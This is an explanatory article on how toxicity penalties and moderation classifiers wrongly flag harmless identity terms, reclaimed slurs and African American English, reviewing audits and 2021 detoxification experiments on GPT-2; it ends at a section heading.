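# How toxicity penalties suppress identity terms and dialects, and whether penalising single tokens helps

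## Toxicity penalties and the harmless text they can reach

Language models learn to write by imitating large collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is abusive. Developers respond with detoxification, which is any change to the training data, the training objective or the generation of text meant to make toxic output rarer. In most of this research, "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A toxicity penalty is a training signal that lowers the probability of text flagged as toxic.

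Collateral suppression is a model's loss of the ability, or the tendency, to handle harmless text that resembles the text developers penalise. Researchers have looked for it mainly in text with identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black", and in text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans use. They usually compare AAE with white-aligned English (WAE), which means either text statistically associated with white American writers or AAE text that someone has rewritten.

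### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, usually words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to continue with "blue" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

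Loss measures how badly the model predicted a text that already exists. For a text of $n$ tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

If the model gives every actual token a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

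Models predict AAE worse than WAE even before detoxification, so a raw loss on AAE does not show the effect of detoxification. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets (perplexities of roughly 250 and 120) in a model that had not been detoxified. They attributed the difference to the scarcity of AAE, which made up about 0.07% of the documents in the training set. To control for this existing difference, they used the loss gap, which is the detoxified model's loss minus the untreated model's loss on the same text.

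### From text to a toxicity score

A toxicity classifier is a separate model trained on a large set of comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. It learns to predict those labels from the words. The best known is Perspective API, a scoring service from Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company Alphabet. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the probability that a text is toxic. As Welbl and colleagues point out, a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is nastier. Researchers commonly count any text that scores above 0.5 as toxic, so a harmless text above that threshold is a false positive.

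The classifier was trained on forum comments, so language model output falls outside its training material. When Gehman and colleagues judged samples of 100 texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Much of the evidence in this field depends on this one tool, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service at December 31, 2026. After that, outside researchers will not be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones on the same scale.

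### Where and when a penalty can act

Toxicity penalties are coarsest when they apply to whole documents. Welbl and colleagues removed every web document that scored above a toxicity threshold from their training set, along with any harmless sentences it contained. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained. A penalty can also apply to a whole response. The same researchers built an output filter that samples up to four continuations and returns the first one that a classifier scores below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none does.

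Fine-grained penalties apply to smaller units, such as a sentence, a span of a few words, or one token. Gehman and colleagues tried two token-level methods that act during generation. Their word filter sets the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero. Their gentler method, "vocabulary shift", learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic or non-toxic text, then adjusts the model's raw scores to favour the non-toxic tokens.

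Developers can also build a token-level penalty into the training objective. Masked loss does not train the model to predict flagged tokens, but keeps them as context for later tokens. Unlikelihood loss lowers a flagged token's probability $p$ by minimising $-\ln(1-p)$, which is large when $p$ is high (2.3 at $p = 0.9$) and close to zero when $p$ is low (0.01 at $p = 0.01$).

The effect of a toxicity penalty depends on the stage at which it is applied as well as the unit it penalises. If developers filter the training data, the model never sees the discarded text, whereas filtering the output leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and affects only what reaches the reader. Penalising a single word should spare the sentence around it, but the same word also occurs in harmless sentences, and only measurement can show whether it is penalised there too.

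### Two harmless sentences

AAE has its own grammar, so its differences from standard English are not mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes it as systematic, rule-governed and regionally diverse, a view linguists have held since William Labov's work in the early 1970s. The standard example is habitual "be", an uninflected "be" that marks something that happens regularly. "The kids be walkin' to the bus stop" means that they usually walk there, not that they are walking there now.

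Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* recounts a 1998 experiment by Janice Jackson that illustrates the rule. Jackson showed children of about five and six a picture of Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster sick in bed without any. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, while the children who spoke only standard English pointed to Elmo. The AAE speakers chose Elmo when asked "Who is eating cookies?", so their grammar made a distinction that the other children's did not.

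Two sentences will serve as test cases from here on:

- "I am a gay man."
- "She be telling people she eight."

The first comes from the research on classifiers below. The second is an attested AAE example in APiCS Online's *Value Only habitual function*, which glosses it as "She is always telling people she is eight." It has habitual "be" and omits "is" before "eight", another regular feature of the dialect. It contains no profanity or reclaimed slur, so any toxicity penalty it receives must come from its grammar.

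### How harmless text gets a toxic label

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to annotation bias and sampling bias in the labelled data. Annotation bias occurs when people mislabel texts. Sampling bias comes from which texts are in the collection, and can arise even when every label is right.

The main evidence for annotation bias comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated how likely each tweet was to be AAE from its vocabulary. That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35). Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that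 annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second classifier's corresponding false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Those figures alone cannot show that the annotators were mistaken, because the AAE tweets in the collections may really have been ruder. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet in each of three conditions. About three quarters of the annotators were white. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the last was told to consider the author's likely race. Annotators judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with no added information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. The tweets were the same in each condition, so roughly a quarter of the "yes"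 answers depended on what the annotator knew about the author. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may be politeness, since people who have just been told about race may not want to look prejudiced.

The study's dialect detector works from words, so "AAE" there means AAE vocabulary at least as much as AAE grammar, which limits how far the results apply to the second test sentence. The paper's best-known example depends on one word. Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. But when Sap and colleagues recomputed the correlations with each word's tweets left out in turn, nearly all of them held. The exception was the "hateful" label in the larger collection, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained one reclaimed slur. A fix for that one word would therefore leave most of the bias in the "abusive"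 label.

Sampling bias is easier to see. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes work at Jigsaw on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, and slides on the same work, hosted by Data Council, list a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." The scores were high because people on Wikipedia used some identity terms largely as insults. The first two columns of figures below are from the paper. The last is calculated from them with Bayes' rule, assuming that 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in the paper's test set.

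| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | about 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | about 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

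In the training data, the word "gay" alone was a good predictor that a comment was toxic. Dixon and colleagues tested whether such imbalances caused false positive rates to vary between identity terms. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to offset the largest imbalances. The variation fell by about 29%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, which is good evidence that the imbalances caused some of the variation.

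Narrower penalties could help with only one of the two faults. If someone writes an insult that includes the word "gay", the label on the whole comment is correct but the word is harmless, so a method that marks only the insulting words could in principle leave "gay" unmarked. If an annotator has misread an AAE sentence, marking smaller pieces of it doesn't correct the misreading. The fault persists in commercial moderation services, whose error rates also differ by group.

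### RealToxicityPrompts and its two scores

Most detoxification studies report their success on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark released in 2020. Gehman and colleagues built it by sampling 25,000 web sentences from each of four bands of Perspective score and cutting each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, is the prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores every continuation.

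Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. With non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum of 0.51 and a probability of 0.48. Even a low rate of toxic continuations can produce a probability that high, because each prompt has 25 of them. If one continuation in 40 were toxic, the probability would be about 0.47. The word filter, the simplest token-level method, bans bad words. It lowered GPT-2's probability only to 0.43 and the vocabulary shift only to 0.39, while further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.23.

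Both scores are still used, but not always with the same meaning. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as an average score across outputs, which is a different quantity. More seriously, both scores inherit the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of sentences like "I am a gay man", a model that stops writing them scores better on the benchmark.

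### Predicting badly, avoiding, answering poorly

Collateral suppression can include getting worse at predicting harmless text, which the loss gap detects without any text generation. A researcher compares the model's loss on a sentence such as "She be telling people she eight" before and after detoxification. In 2021, Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both found disproportionate damage of this kind.

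A model can also predict such sentences almost as well as before yet hardly ever produce them. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the filtered system produces that text with at least $\varepsilon$ times its old probability. Its loss per token therefore rises by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. If a filter discards 99 out of 100 texts that mention gay men, the loss on such a text of 100 tokens rises by no more than 0.046, under 5% in perplexity, even though these texts have almost disappeared from the output. A small loss gap is therefore not evidence that a model is unbiased, although a large one is evidence of bias.

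Whether a model avoids a dialect has to be measured in the text it writes. De Timmerman and colleagues had three configurations of commercial models continue interviews with AAE speakers, without mentioning dialect. At least one of five AAE features appeared in 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns, compared with 14% of 100 turns spoken by people. The configuration that was best at recognising the features used them least. Models can underuse the dialect even when asked for it directly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked for tweets in AAE and found habitual "be" 4.3 times per 10,000 sentences from a small Llama model and 35.8 times from a Gemma model, compared with 44.1 in human tweets. Neither study isolates toxicity penalties as the cause, and scarce training data could produce the same shortfall.

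Finally, a model may answer harmless text poorly by changing the subject, missing the meaning or refusing. Catching this requires judging the reply itself, so Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare continuations for topic, fluency and style, in addition to computing perplexity. Adding dialect to a reply does not necessarily improve it. De Timmerman and colleagues cite work in which AAE-speaking raters liked chatbots less as the density of AAE features in their output rose. A good answer to "She be telling people she eight" may contain no AAE, as long as it reflects that she tells people this habitually.

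## Whose harmless speech moderation systems flag

A toxicity penalty applies to whatever text a classifier flags, so harmless text is most at risk of suppression when the classifier flags it by mistake. Several audits show which kinds of harmless text classifiers flag. The auditors ran classifiers on existing text, mostly social media posts, and did not train language models on the results, so the effect of a penalty has to be inferred from the classifiers' errors.

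### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), the broadest of these audits, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four labelled datasets, each roughly half hateful. The hate is mostly explicit in Civil Comments, which contains long comments, and in HateXplain, which contains short posts. In ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), it is mostly implicit, expressed through stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs. Software generated much of ToxiGen, while people wrote SBIC.

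Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, then the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
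| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

One figure looks wrong. OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful statements, not 33.2%.

The error rates depend heavily on the text. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On HateXplain it flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts. It did well on Civil Comments, but that dataset comes from Jigsaw, the company that makes Perspective, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs on other text.

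The services tended to over-flag text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. The worst single case was Google's service on ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 statements were harmless, but the service flagged 385, including at least 185 harmless ones. A different threshold would not have fixed this. AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Google's service got 49% on the ToxiGen test for Jewish people and 31% on the HateXplain one, while random scores would give 50%.

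By contrast, most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular missed hate against Asian and Latinx people. The services both flagged harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people and missed implicit hate against them.

Error rates alone can mislead, because texts about one group may be harder to judge than texts about another. So Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also swapped identity terms while keeping the rest of the sentence the same, using 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from real posts. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. Terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than terms for white people ("Being Latinx is fun" got 0.24 and "Being White is fun" 0.33), which is consistent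 with the services missing hate against Latinx people.

The researchers used SHAP to find out which words caused the mistakes. SHAP masks different combinations of words in a text, records how the classifier's score changes, and assigns each word its average contribution to the score. The five most influential words in OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. In the hateful texts that services missed, the influential words included pleasant ones such as "lucky", "health" and "brave". The researchers applied SHAP only to errors, so the lists don't show how much the services rely on these words when they classify texts correctly.

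Much of both kinds of error occurs because moderation systems rely on identity terms. They score harmless sentences that name a group too high and hateful ones that avoid the name too low. Using these scores as a training penalty would push a model away from "I am a gay man" much more than from coded insults about gay men.

Dialect is harder to assess from this audit. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 928 false positives by hand. Neutral mentions of a group made up between 6% of the sample (for Perspective) and 27% (for Microsoft), reclaimed words up to 10%, and dialect between 1% and 7%. The researchers judged another 2% to 13% to be hateful, so some of the "false positives" were errors in the datasets. The dialect figures are shares of all false positives and depend on how much dialect the datasets contain, so they don't show how likely a service is to flag a sentence like "She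 be telling people she eight."

### Twitter's search for over-flagged words

An audit that starts from a list of groups can only find problems with those groups. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) started from the errors instead in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*. They worked at Twitter on a model that kept mildly abusive tweets from being recommended to people who did not follow the author. A false positive reduced the author's reach but did not delete the tweet.

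The team trained a simple word-based model to predict which tweets the abuse model had wrongly flagged, then examined the 350 words, out of 6,313, that most strongly predicted such an error. Many were familiar identity terms, such as "gay", "muslim", "black" and "trans", but the list also included "white", "male", "palestine", "ethiopia", many political labels, several reclaimed slurs, and "racist", which people often use when they object to abuse. "Ass" and "fuckin" were also on the list, though they are not always insults. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", as in the example from Sap and colleagues.

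Yee and colleagues counted a flag as wrong only if most of five human annotators had called the tweet harmless. If the annotators misread an AAE tweet as abusive and the model did the same, the flag counted as correct. The method can therefore detect over-flagging that comes from unbalanced training data, but not over-flagging that comes from the annotators. The team acknowledges that its labels probably have such biases, especially for AAE and reclaimed words.

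A 2022 study by Harris and colleagues found that profanity and word choice contribute more to classifiers' bias against AAE than its grammar does. If that holds generally, "She be telling people she eight" is less likely to be flagged than an equally harmless AAE sentence with a swear word.

### Words whose meaning depends on the speaker

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case than identity terms, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested this with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They made templates from 109 tweets that used slurs in potentially non-derogatory ways, and inserted eight different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators then judged whether each text was harmful, first assuming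 the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then assuming the author did not.

The annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was in-group and 82.4% when the author was an outsider. All five models tested did badly on the in-group judgements. GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful texts by in-group authors, but only 18% of the in-group texts it flagged were harmful, so flagging every text would have worked almost as well. The models' scores also depended too much on which slur was used. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, but at least 19% of the variation in the scores from each of the three large language models.

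To make the test difficult, Dorn and colleagues selected tweets that Detoxify, one of the five models, already rated as highly toxic, so these error rates do not apply to everyday gender-queer speech.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that getting better labels is not as simple as asking members of the community. They gave 21 annotators 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a sexist one (the "b-word"). Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur in question. Among other things, the annotators decided whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if not.

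The annotators agreed very little, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On whether to report a post, alpha was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.15 for outsiders. It did not exceed 0.33 on any question about any of the slurs. On whether the n-word was reclaimed, agreement was slightly worse than chance (-0.025).

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons. One trans participant did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed mostly by cisgender gay men. Missing context also played a part, since the annotators saw each post without the surrounding conversation. Two annotators gave the same tweet opposite labels because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

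In the study by Dorn and colleagues, by contrast, agreement was high (a kappa of 0.80 on a similar scale for in-group authors), although both teams recruited through the organisation Queer in AI. The difference may be due to what the annotators were asked. Dorn's applied a written definition of harm with eleven criteria, while Chance's received no training and gave their own view of what a moderation model should report. Annotators can apply a detailed definition consistently whether or not their community accepts it. One study had six annotators and the other 21, too few to reliably estimate opinion in a whole community, and Chance and colleagues say that they were not aiming for a representative sample.

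The same study compared the annotators' judgments with Perspective's scores. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 if they assumed a Black author, but only 0.14 if they assumed an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored the posts as if outsiders had written them all. It gave all 100 posts a score of at least 0.40, including one whose author hated being called the word. The gaps for the b-word were 0.18 and 0.22, which did not show this pattern.

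### Should a language model use reclaimed words?

All of this concerns text that people write. Welbl and colleagues argue that generated text is different because a language model has no identity, so it cannot belong to a group whose members can acceptably use a reclaimed slur. They consider it unsafe for a model to produce such terms, but accept that this approach would be wrong for some applications.

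Dorn and colleagues' results support this if we treat a model as an outsider, since their annotators judged 82.4% of the texts harmful when written by an outsider. But they were less likely to object when the outsider was quoting someone, recalling an incident, discussing the slur or opposing abuse. A model often does one of these things when it summarises a post or helps someone describe harassment.

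The objection to avoidance is that it erases ordinary in-group speech, especially when a model works on a user's own text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a model continuing a real AAE tweet preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to the equally valid "Imma stay in my room". The paper cites 2025 research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. "Imma" is not a slur, so this is only indirect evidence about reclaimed words, but it does show that a model's lack of identity is a weak reason to change an author's in-group speech.

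The two positions mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Welbl and colleagues mainly discuss text that a model produces on its own account, while their critics mainly discuss a user's text that a model continues or edits. Even on the stricter view, a model has to understand reclaimed words when it reads them. That favours restricting its output over removing text with those words from the training data, which would make the model worse at both understanding and using them.

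Because Chance and colleagues found disagreement within the community, people who want models to use reclaimed words cannot point to a rule that the community shares. But a general ban would also favour some members' views over others', and it would apply one rule to three words with very different histories.

### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers might make it possible to reduce toxicity without worsening coverage of marginalised groups. Researchers have tried several ways of building such classifiers, with mixed results.

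One way to reduce over-flagging is to balance the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did with some success. Yee and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale, adding about 46,000 randomly sampled tweets with over-flagged keywords to a training set of about 515,000.

For each keyword, they estimated how often an abusive tweet without the keyword scored higher than a harmless tweet with it. The difference between the best and worst keywords shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. But the spread across all the keywords hardly changed (0.063 to 0.062), and the model got worse on some of them. The team looked for a property of the data that would explain which keywords improved and found none. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Balancing data takes little effort and seems to help a little, but developers cannot assume it has worked for any particular word.

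When annotators misread a dialect, adding more data with the same labels cannot correct the error. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou and colleagues changed the labels instead. They used a language model to translate tweets in African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English, then gave each original tweet the toxicity label that a classifier assigned to its translation. This weakened the association between AAE and toxicity, and it worked better than debiasing a model trained on the original labels. They presented the method as a proof of concept because the new labels were generated automatically and are only as good as the translations. It also doesn't help with reclaimed words, whose offensiveness depends on who is speaking.

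The natural remedy for those is to tell the classifier about the speaker. Dorn and colleagues did this with three large language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Stating that an in-group member had written the post helped GPT-3.5 somewhat and the other two hardly at all. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more. The share of flagged in-group texts that were harmful rose from 18% to 31% for GPT-3.5 and from 19% to 40% for LLaMA 2, so most of the flags were still wrong. Mistral's share rose from 24% to 32%, but it caught 28% of the harmful texts, down from 65%.

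The models also failed to use clues in the text. On posts that were clearly by an in-group member, for instance because the author wrote "us", at most 19% of any large language model's flags were correct, even with the worked examples. Few of these posts were harmful, which makes a low figure more likely, but a model that used the clue would have flagged far fewer of them.

Using information about speakers also raises practical problems. A platform would have to ask users about their race, gender or sexuality, or guess. Chance and colleagues oppose guessing because it would support surveillance. When a developer scores a language model's own output, there is no speaker to describe.

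### Moderation by large language models

Newer moderation systems are large language models, and many take a written policy as an instruction. In principle, such a system could use context that older classifiers ignored. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight models on the 300 posts described above, which contain reclaimed and derogatory slurs. Four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

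None of the eight systems reliably agreed with the community annotators, and those built for moderation did about as well as the others. All of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The researchers could steer only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions.

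Two features of the test make these results hard to interpret. First, the annotators agreed no better than chance on whether the n-word was reclaimed, so no system could have matched them closely on those posts. Some of the apparent failure on Black communities' language may come from the labels. Second, neither LlamaGuard nor WildGuard classifies slurs as reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers counted any text they flagged as unsafe or harmful as a derogatory use, even though the systems may have flagged it for another reason. The models also date from around 2024, and current ones may do better.

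The test covers slurs but not dialect grammar. No comparable public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how moderators based on large language models treat harmless AAE, so whether they would flag "She be telling people she eight" is unknown.

### The end of Perspective API

The question is becoming urgent because Perspective closes at the end of 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February. Its notice says there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with migration. No single successor has replaced it, but some platforms are turning to general language models. For example, in the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the makers of the forum software Discourse point users to a plugin that uses a language model to sort posts according to each community's own instructions.

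Perspective's closure matters more to detoxification research than the loss of one moderation tool would suggest. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models, so its mistakes could affect both the models and their scores.

The team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can keep studying its biases on those texts. But the scores changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it didn't number the versions. When other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Published toxicity scores from different years may therefore differ even if the language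 models behaved identically.

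## Two 2021 experiments on detoxified language models

Two studies published in 2021 found that detoxification makes language models worse at handling harmless text about minority groups or in AAE. Both compared detoxified models with an untreated one, so they measured the damage directly, whereas audits of classifiers give only indirect evidence of it. Xu and colleagues applied four existing methods to GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, mainly filtered the training text of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

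Today's models are far more capable than those in either experiment, so the exact effect sizes probably don't carry over. The comparisons still matter because most studies of newer, narrower penalties did not measure effects on groups or dialects.

### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

All four methods in the first study relied on toxicity labels from Civil Comments, Jigsaw's dataset of online comments. Xu and colleagues dropped the comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, which left the clearer cases.

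The simplest method, called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), is to continue training GPT-2 on only the nontoxic comments. Neural networks tend to lose abilities that further training doesn't use, so DAPT is meant to make GPT-2 lose its ability to produce toxic text.

The second method, PPLM, adjusts GPT-2's computations as it generates text, without changing its parameters. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced it in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). GPT-2 represents the text so far as a set of internal numbers, called hidden states. The developer trains a small classifier to predict toxicity from those numbers. Before each new token, PPLM calculates which small change to the hidden states would most reduce the predicted toxicity, and shifts them a few steps in that direction. GPT-2 then predicts the next token from the altered states. Since large shifts produce gibberish,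 PPLM also pulls the predictions back towards those of the original model.

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on prompts that name groups. GPT-2's continuations were toxic 10% of the time after "Asians", 12% after "Jews" and 8% after "Blacks". With PPLM the rates were 6%, 4% and 10%, so toxicity rose slightly after "Blacks". On strings designed to provoke racist output, PPLM reduced toxicity from 63.6% to 4.6%. These tests measured how often continuations were toxic, but not whether the model could still handle harmless text about the same groups.

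GeDi, the third method, uses a second, smaller language model as a guide. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained the guide on comments that each carried a "toxic" or "nontoxic" label, so it can predict the next token under either label. Comparing the two predictions with Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text would be nontoxic if it continued with a given token. GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this number, raised to a power $\omega$, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

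$$P_{\text{GeDi}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times P(\text{nontoxic} \mid x_{\le t})^{\,\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, GPT-2 gives "gay" a probability of 1% after "I am a", and the guide puts the chance that the text is nontoxic at 0.6 if it continues with "gay" and at 0.95 if it continues with anything else. At $\omega = 0.3$, the probability of "gay" falls only to 0.87%. At $\omega = 5$ it falls to 0.10%, and at $\omega = 30$, Krause and colleagues' default, to about one in 100 million. GeDi also has a filtering step that sets the probability of some low-scoring tokens to exactly zero. Even a moderately lower nontoxicity score can therefore remove a word from the output almost completely.

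The fourth method, output filtering, generates ten continuations and returns the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

### Perplexity on paired tweets

To compare dialects fairly, Xu and colleagues needed pairs of texts with the same meaning. They took them from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020), for which crowdworkers rewrote 2,019 AAE tweets in standard English. Native AAE speakers checked 156 of the pairs and judged that 90% of those had the same intent. The "WAE" texts in this comparison are therefore rewritten AAE tweets, not tweets by white authors.

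Xu and colleagues used Perspective to divide the pairs into toxic and harmless ones. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". The table gives GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text. The numbers in brackets are multiples of the untreated model's perplexity, calculated from the study's figures.

| Text | Untreated | Further training | PPLM | GeDi ($\omega = 0.3$) |
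|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic WAE | 70 | 222 (3.2) | 160 (2.3) | 202 (2.9) |
| Harmless WAE | 62 | 156 (2.5) | 133 (2.1) | 95 (1.5) |
| Harmless AAE | 193 | 540 (2.8) | 425 (2.2) | 328 (1.7) |
| Harmless, with identity terms | 129 | 425 (3.3) | 555 (4.3) | 384 (3.0) |

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. All three methods raised perplexity by a larger factor on harmless tweets with identity terms than on toxic WAE tweets. For PPLM, the factor was nearly twice as large.

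The effect on AAE is much smaller than the paper's wording suggests. Xu and colleagues call the increase in perplexity on AAE disproportionately large, which is true of the raw numbers, since PPLM added 232 to the perplexity of AAE and 71 to that of WAE. But the perplexity of AAE was already three times that of WAE before detoxification. Comparing the factors by which perplexity rose allows for this, because the logarithm of each factor is the increase in loss. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.2 for AAE and 2.1 for WAE with PPLM, 2.8 and 2.5 with further training, and 1.7 and 1.5 with GeDi. The factor was larger for AAE with all three methods, but at these settings the differences are modest.

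The identity-term result also has a weakness because its tweets have no matched partners. They may differ from the paired tweets in topic, date and style as well as in the words that name groups. For example, Groenwold's team removed hashtags and emoji from the paired tweets, but Xu's team mentions no such cleaning for the identity tweets. A better control would swap the term in each tweet and leave everything else unchanged.

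The test may also understate the damage. It uses Perspective scores to identify harmless identity tweets, so it leaves out harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags, which a toxicity penalty is most likely to affect.

### How strength changes the result

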